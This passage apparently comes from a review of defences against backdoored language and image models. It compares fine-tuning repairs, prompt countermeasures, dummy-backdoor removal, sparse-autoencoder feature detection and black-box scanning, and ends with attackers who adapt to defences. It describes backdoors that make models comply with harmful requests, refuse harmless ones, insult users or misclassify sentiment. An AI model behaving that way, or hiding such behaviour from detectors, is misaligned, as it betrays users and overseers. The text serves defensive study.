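| The trigger | Testing for the backdoor directly and filtering inputs | Nearly everyone |

A user who has the developer's clean release can often run that instead and delete the suspect copy. Repair matters more to users who have no clean release, or who need something the copy adds, such as a smaller file size.

### Searching for an unknown task and trigger

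Suppose a user knows that a backdoor targets film reviews and that its trigger is a single token. She could add each of the about 50,000 tokens in GPT-Neo's vocabulary to a clearly positive review, note which ones produce "Negative", and test those on other reviews. Words like "awful" would also turn up because of their ordinary meaning, but she could check the list by hand.

If she knows neither the task nor the length of the trigger, the search grows quickly. With $K$ possible tasks, a vocabulary of $V$ tokens and a trigger of $k$ tokens, the number of combinations is

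$$K \times V^{k}$$

A task-specific backdoor responds only to the right combination of task and trigger, so the user has to test each trigger on each task. With 100 tasks and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 5 million combinations for a one-token trigger and 250 billion for a two-token trigger. If the user tries the correct trigger in a translation request but the backdoor targets another task, the model translates normally and the test doesn't reveal the backdoor. A task-agnostic backdoor is easier to find in this respect because the user can test triggers on any task.

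The user also has to recognise a bad output. This is easy when the model mislabels a positive review, but for an unknown task she needs correct answers to compare with, and she may miss a subtle error in a long answer. A search through the vocabulary would also miss triggers that aren't strings, such as the input lengths and dates in the agent experiments.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary text

Retraining might remove a backdoor that the user can't find. Kandpal and colleagues tested this by retraining a backdoored model with 2.7 billion parameters on ordinary text. The user needs the weights and some clean text but doesn't have to know the task or the trigger.

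| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6% | 83% |
| Backdoored | 97% | 93% |
| Retrained on web pages (OpenWebText) | 13% | 86% |
| Retrained on books (BooksCorpus) | 6% | 87% |
| Retrained on Wikipedia (Wikitext-103) | 37% | 73% |

Text from books brought the attack success rate (ASR) back to the original model's level. Wikipedia text left the ASR at six times that level and the accuracy 10 points below the original model's, although Kandpal and colleagues describe the results for all the collections as similar.

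The researchers found that 500 steps of retraining were enough to repair the model, however long the attacker had trained the backdoor. Pretraining such a model takes 400,000 steps, so the repair takes little compute by comparison. They also point out that books and Wikipedia are harder for an attacker to poison than web pages. But they report results only for the target task after the repair, so it is unclear how the retraining affected translation and the other auxiliary tasks.

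### Fine-tuning on one task at a time

Abad and colleagues had much less success with Painter, the image model. They first assumed that the user knows which task the attacker targeted and retrains the model on clean data for that task, going through the data five times. Before retraining, the trigger lowered the segmentation score by 89.80%. Retraining on 1% or 10% of the segmentation data reduced this drop to 87.76%, and using all 20,000 images reduced it only to 73.47%. The model retrained on all the images therefore scored about 0.13 on triggered images, compared with the original model's 0.49 on clean ones.

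The paper's low-light figures don't support its claim that retraining removed the backdoors from the two simpler tasks, low-light enhancement and deraining. After retraining on all the data, the loss in PSNR, a measure of image quality in decibels, fell from 42.32% to 38.92%, which is still above the 30% the researchers use to define a successful attack.

For deraining, the experiments also covered a user who doesn't know the target task and retrains on the wrong one. The table shows how far the triggered scores remained below the original model's. SSIM measures structural similarity.

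| Retraining data | Loss in PSNR | Loss in SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.94% | 52.38% |
| All deraining data (task known) | 30.47% | 16.47% |
| All segmentation data (task unknown) | 50.91% | 43.53% |
| All low-light data (task unknown) | 54.20% | 49.41% |

The segmentation set repaired less of the damage than the deraining set, although it has 20,000 images and the deraining set has 13,000. In this test at least, matching the target task mattered more than the amount of data. Abad and colleagues advise users to retrain any untrusted model on the largest possible combination of datasets, but they didn't test a combination.

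### Why the two results might differ

The difference in data is one possible explanation. Books and web pages contain many kinds of writing, including opinions much like those in film reviews, while each of Painter's retraining sets covered one task. But Wikipedia also covers many subjects and did worse than books, so variety can't be the whole explanation.

The two papers also measure different things. ASR can return to its normal level while the model is still worse than before in other ways, whereas degradation includes all the remaining harm. Some of that harm may come from the green square hiding part of the photograph, which retraining cannot fix.

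The models and attacks also differ. One model has 2.7 billion parameters and continues text, while the other has 371 million and fills in images. Kandpal and colleagues' attack kept the altered weights close to the originals to protect the model's other abilities, and a small change may be easier to undo.

Neither paper isolated any of these differences. A first step would be to retrain one backdoored model on several kinds of data and score the results with both measures.

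Clean training can also make a backdoor worse. Some of the backdoors described earlier stay inactive until the user fine-tunes the model, and one that began in an agent's pretraining data became much stronger during the developer's clean training.

### Changing only the prompt

People who use a model through an API can't retrain the weights, but they control the prompt. Kandpal and colleagues weakened their backdoors by putting the trigger into correctly labelled demonstrations, which shows the model that the trigger has nothing to do with the answer. The attack success rate fell further as more demonstrations contained the trigger. The effect was weaker in larger models, which the researchers take as a sign that these models rely more on their training and less on the prompt.

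This defence requires the user to know the trigger, and a user who knows it could just delete it from incoming text or reject any query that contains it. The result is therefore more useful as evidence that a prompt can counteract a backdoor in the weights than as a practical defence.

Abad and colleagues looked for a protective prompt without using the trigger. They tested 485 example pairs with triggered queries on the model with the low-light backdoor. The average PSNR ranged only from 7.2 decibels with the worst pair to 7.5 with the best, while the original model scores 22.26 on clean queries. The paper's main results give 12.84 decibels for triggered queries under the same attack, and it doesn't explain the difference. On either figure, choosing a different example pair did not restore the model's performance.

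Adding clean demonstrations, as ICLShield does against context poisoning, is also unlikely to stop a backdoor in the weights. Kandpal and colleagues' main tests used four clean demonstrations in every prompt, and the sentiment backdoor in their largest model still worked every time.

### Removing a backdoor by planting another

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repair for users who have the weights but don't know the trigger. The user plants a second backdoor with a trigger she chooses, then trains the model to respond normally to that trigger. If the two backdoors rely on the same internal mechanism, removing hers should weaken the attacker's too.

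To see whether backdoors share a mechanism, the researchers measured how a trigger changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. With $h_\ell(x)$ for the activations at layer $\ell$, the average change is

$$\Delta_\ell(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_\ell(t(x)) - h_\ell(x)\big]$$

The cosine similarity of two changes is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, the changes had a similarity between 0.8 and 1.0 in the middle and later layers. For triggers of different kinds, such as a string and a literary style, it was still between 0.6 and 0.8.

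All these backdoors were designed to make the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives their attack success rate (ASR) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before repair, after repair and, for comparison, after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals.

| Attacker's trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning on refusals | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% | 57.6% | 1.0% |
| Shakespearean style | 92.9% | 87.9% | 7.1% |
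| Sentence structure | 77.8% | 24.2% | 2.0% |

The repair took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. It didn't lower Llama's score for general helpfulness, but it lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's by about half a point out of ten. Each ASR comes from a single run with 99 requests, so 1.0% means that the model complied once. The method also worked against backdoors that made the model insult the user or give wrong answers to mathematics problems, when the dummy backdoor had the same objective as the attacker's.

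The user therefore has to know what the attacker wants. Iwahana and colleagues tested a wrong guess by planting a dummy backdoor that makes the model insult the user in models whose real backdoor makes them comply with harmful requests. Training almost completely removed the dummy from all three models. The real backdoor's attack success rate fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, but rose slightly in Mistral, from 82.8% to 83.8%. A user who checked only her own trigger would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

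Planting several dummies with different objectives might help, but the researchers haven't tried this and note that the possible objectives are practically unlimited. They call removing a backdoor without knowing its objective a fundamental open challenge. For a task-specific backdoor, the user would presumably have to guess both the target task and the output the attacker wants, such as "negative" for film reviews.

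### Features that different backdoors share

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for signs that backdoors with different objectives have in common. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean model and its backdoored copy and ranked the features by how much their activity differed:

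$$\Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[z_i^{\text{backdoored}}(t(x)) - z_i^{\text{clean}}(t(x))\big]$$

Here $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. They selected five features that ranked near the top for at least two of three backdoors in the model Qwen3-8B. They then tested these features on four backdoors not used in the selection, so this is a closer test of unknown behaviour than the dummy method's main results.

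Suppressing a single feature sometimes worked very well. Suppressing one feature completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on a backdoor that makes it misclassify sentiment. Suppressing another reduced the sentiment backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) by 96%, but the refusal backdoor's by only 44%. A user who didn't know what the backdoor did wouldn't know which feature to suppress. When the attacker had planted the sentiment backdoor by editing the weights directly, suppressing a single feature never reduced its ASR by more than 42%.

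For detection, the researchers trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. They report AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random triggered prompt higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC ranged from 0.601 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.807 on Gemma-3-12B. The best single feature usually did better, between 0.697 and 0.868, but again a user would need to know which feature to choose.

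These scores are well short of what a user would need, because triggered prompts are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, even a detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of clean prompts would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. The method also flags individual prompts, so it can't show that a model is clean before the trigger arrives. To find the features, the user needs the model's weights, a suitable autoencoder for the model, and at least one known backdoor with a clean version for comparison.

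Mahmoud and colleagues also blocked the shared features while a model trained on poisoned data. In Qwen3-8B, this reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of one backdoor from 95% to 3% and that of the sentiment backdoor from 100% to 9%, without using the trigger or identifying the poisoned examples. On the smaller Gemma model, one backdoor's ASR fell only from 32% to 29%. Blocking features during training could help a developer who fine-tunes on data from strangers, but not someone who downloads a model after the attacker has finished training it.

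### Testing from the outside

A user without access to the weights can still look for strange outputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tests a method called self-feeding, which starts with an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a joke, and uses each reply as the next prompt. This is meant to make the text drift towards the material the attacker used for fine-tuning and eventually trigger the backdoor.

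The researchers tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models, with up to ten steps per run. The backdoor appeared in 23 of the 120 runs (19.2%), across five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt revealed it for only one of the 120 prompt-model pairs.

If runs were independent and each had a 19.2% chance of exposing the backdoor, 20 runs would have a 98.6% chance of exposing it at least once. But the rate depended heavily on the model, from 10 of 20 runs on Qwen-3 to none on Gemma-3, so more prompts would help much less with some models than the average suggests.

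The clean version of Llama-3.2 triggered two false alarms, one because it mentioned surveillance cameras while listing uses of image recognition. The backdoored version triggered only one alarm, so a user comparing the two would have suspected the wrong one. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms while still exposing five models, but the researchers chose that limit using the same results.

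With this method, the user doesn't need to know the trigger, but she must be able to recognise malicious output. That was unusually easy in this test because the backdoors produced explicit labels for types of attack, such as data theft. Backdoor samples also made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, so it isn't surprising that the models drifted towards producing them. The study didn't test a backdoor that corrupts a task chosen by the user. If the attacker's output were a wrong sentiment label or a poor translation, nothing in a self-feeding conversation would look suspicious.

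The study also summarises ICLScan, a 2025 method by Pang and colleagues that uses in-context learning to test for backdoors. The user writes mostly normal demonstrations and adds a few that link a new trigger to the suspected malicious output. A backdoored model learns this link much more readily than a clean one. ICLScan distinguished the two almost perfectly with 10 to 20 queries, but the user must already know what type of output the attacker wants.

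Another method in the summary, BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025), tries to reconstruct the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the vocabulary and follows the continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability, so it needs the model's output probabilities, which not every API provides. Its average AUROC was 0.98 across 153 models, a much stronger result than self-feeding's. However, it relies on the links between successive tokens in a fixed output, so it has no sequence to follow when the attacker's output is a one-word label or a wrong answer that changes with every prompt.

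### When the attacker knows the defence

Abad, Krček and colleagues found that only about 58% of the defence papers they reviewed considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. Neither Iwahana and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues tested their defence against such an attacker. Both defences depend on backdoors producing similar internal changes, so an attacker might try to build a backdoor that produces different changes.

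A malicious publisher is well placed to do this because it can test and retrain its model before release. Iwahana and colleagues argue that their method is harder to prepare for, because the user chooses the dummy trigger after receiving the model. But in their tests, several kinds of dummy trigger worked about equally well, so an attacker may not need to guess the exact one to prepare for the defence.
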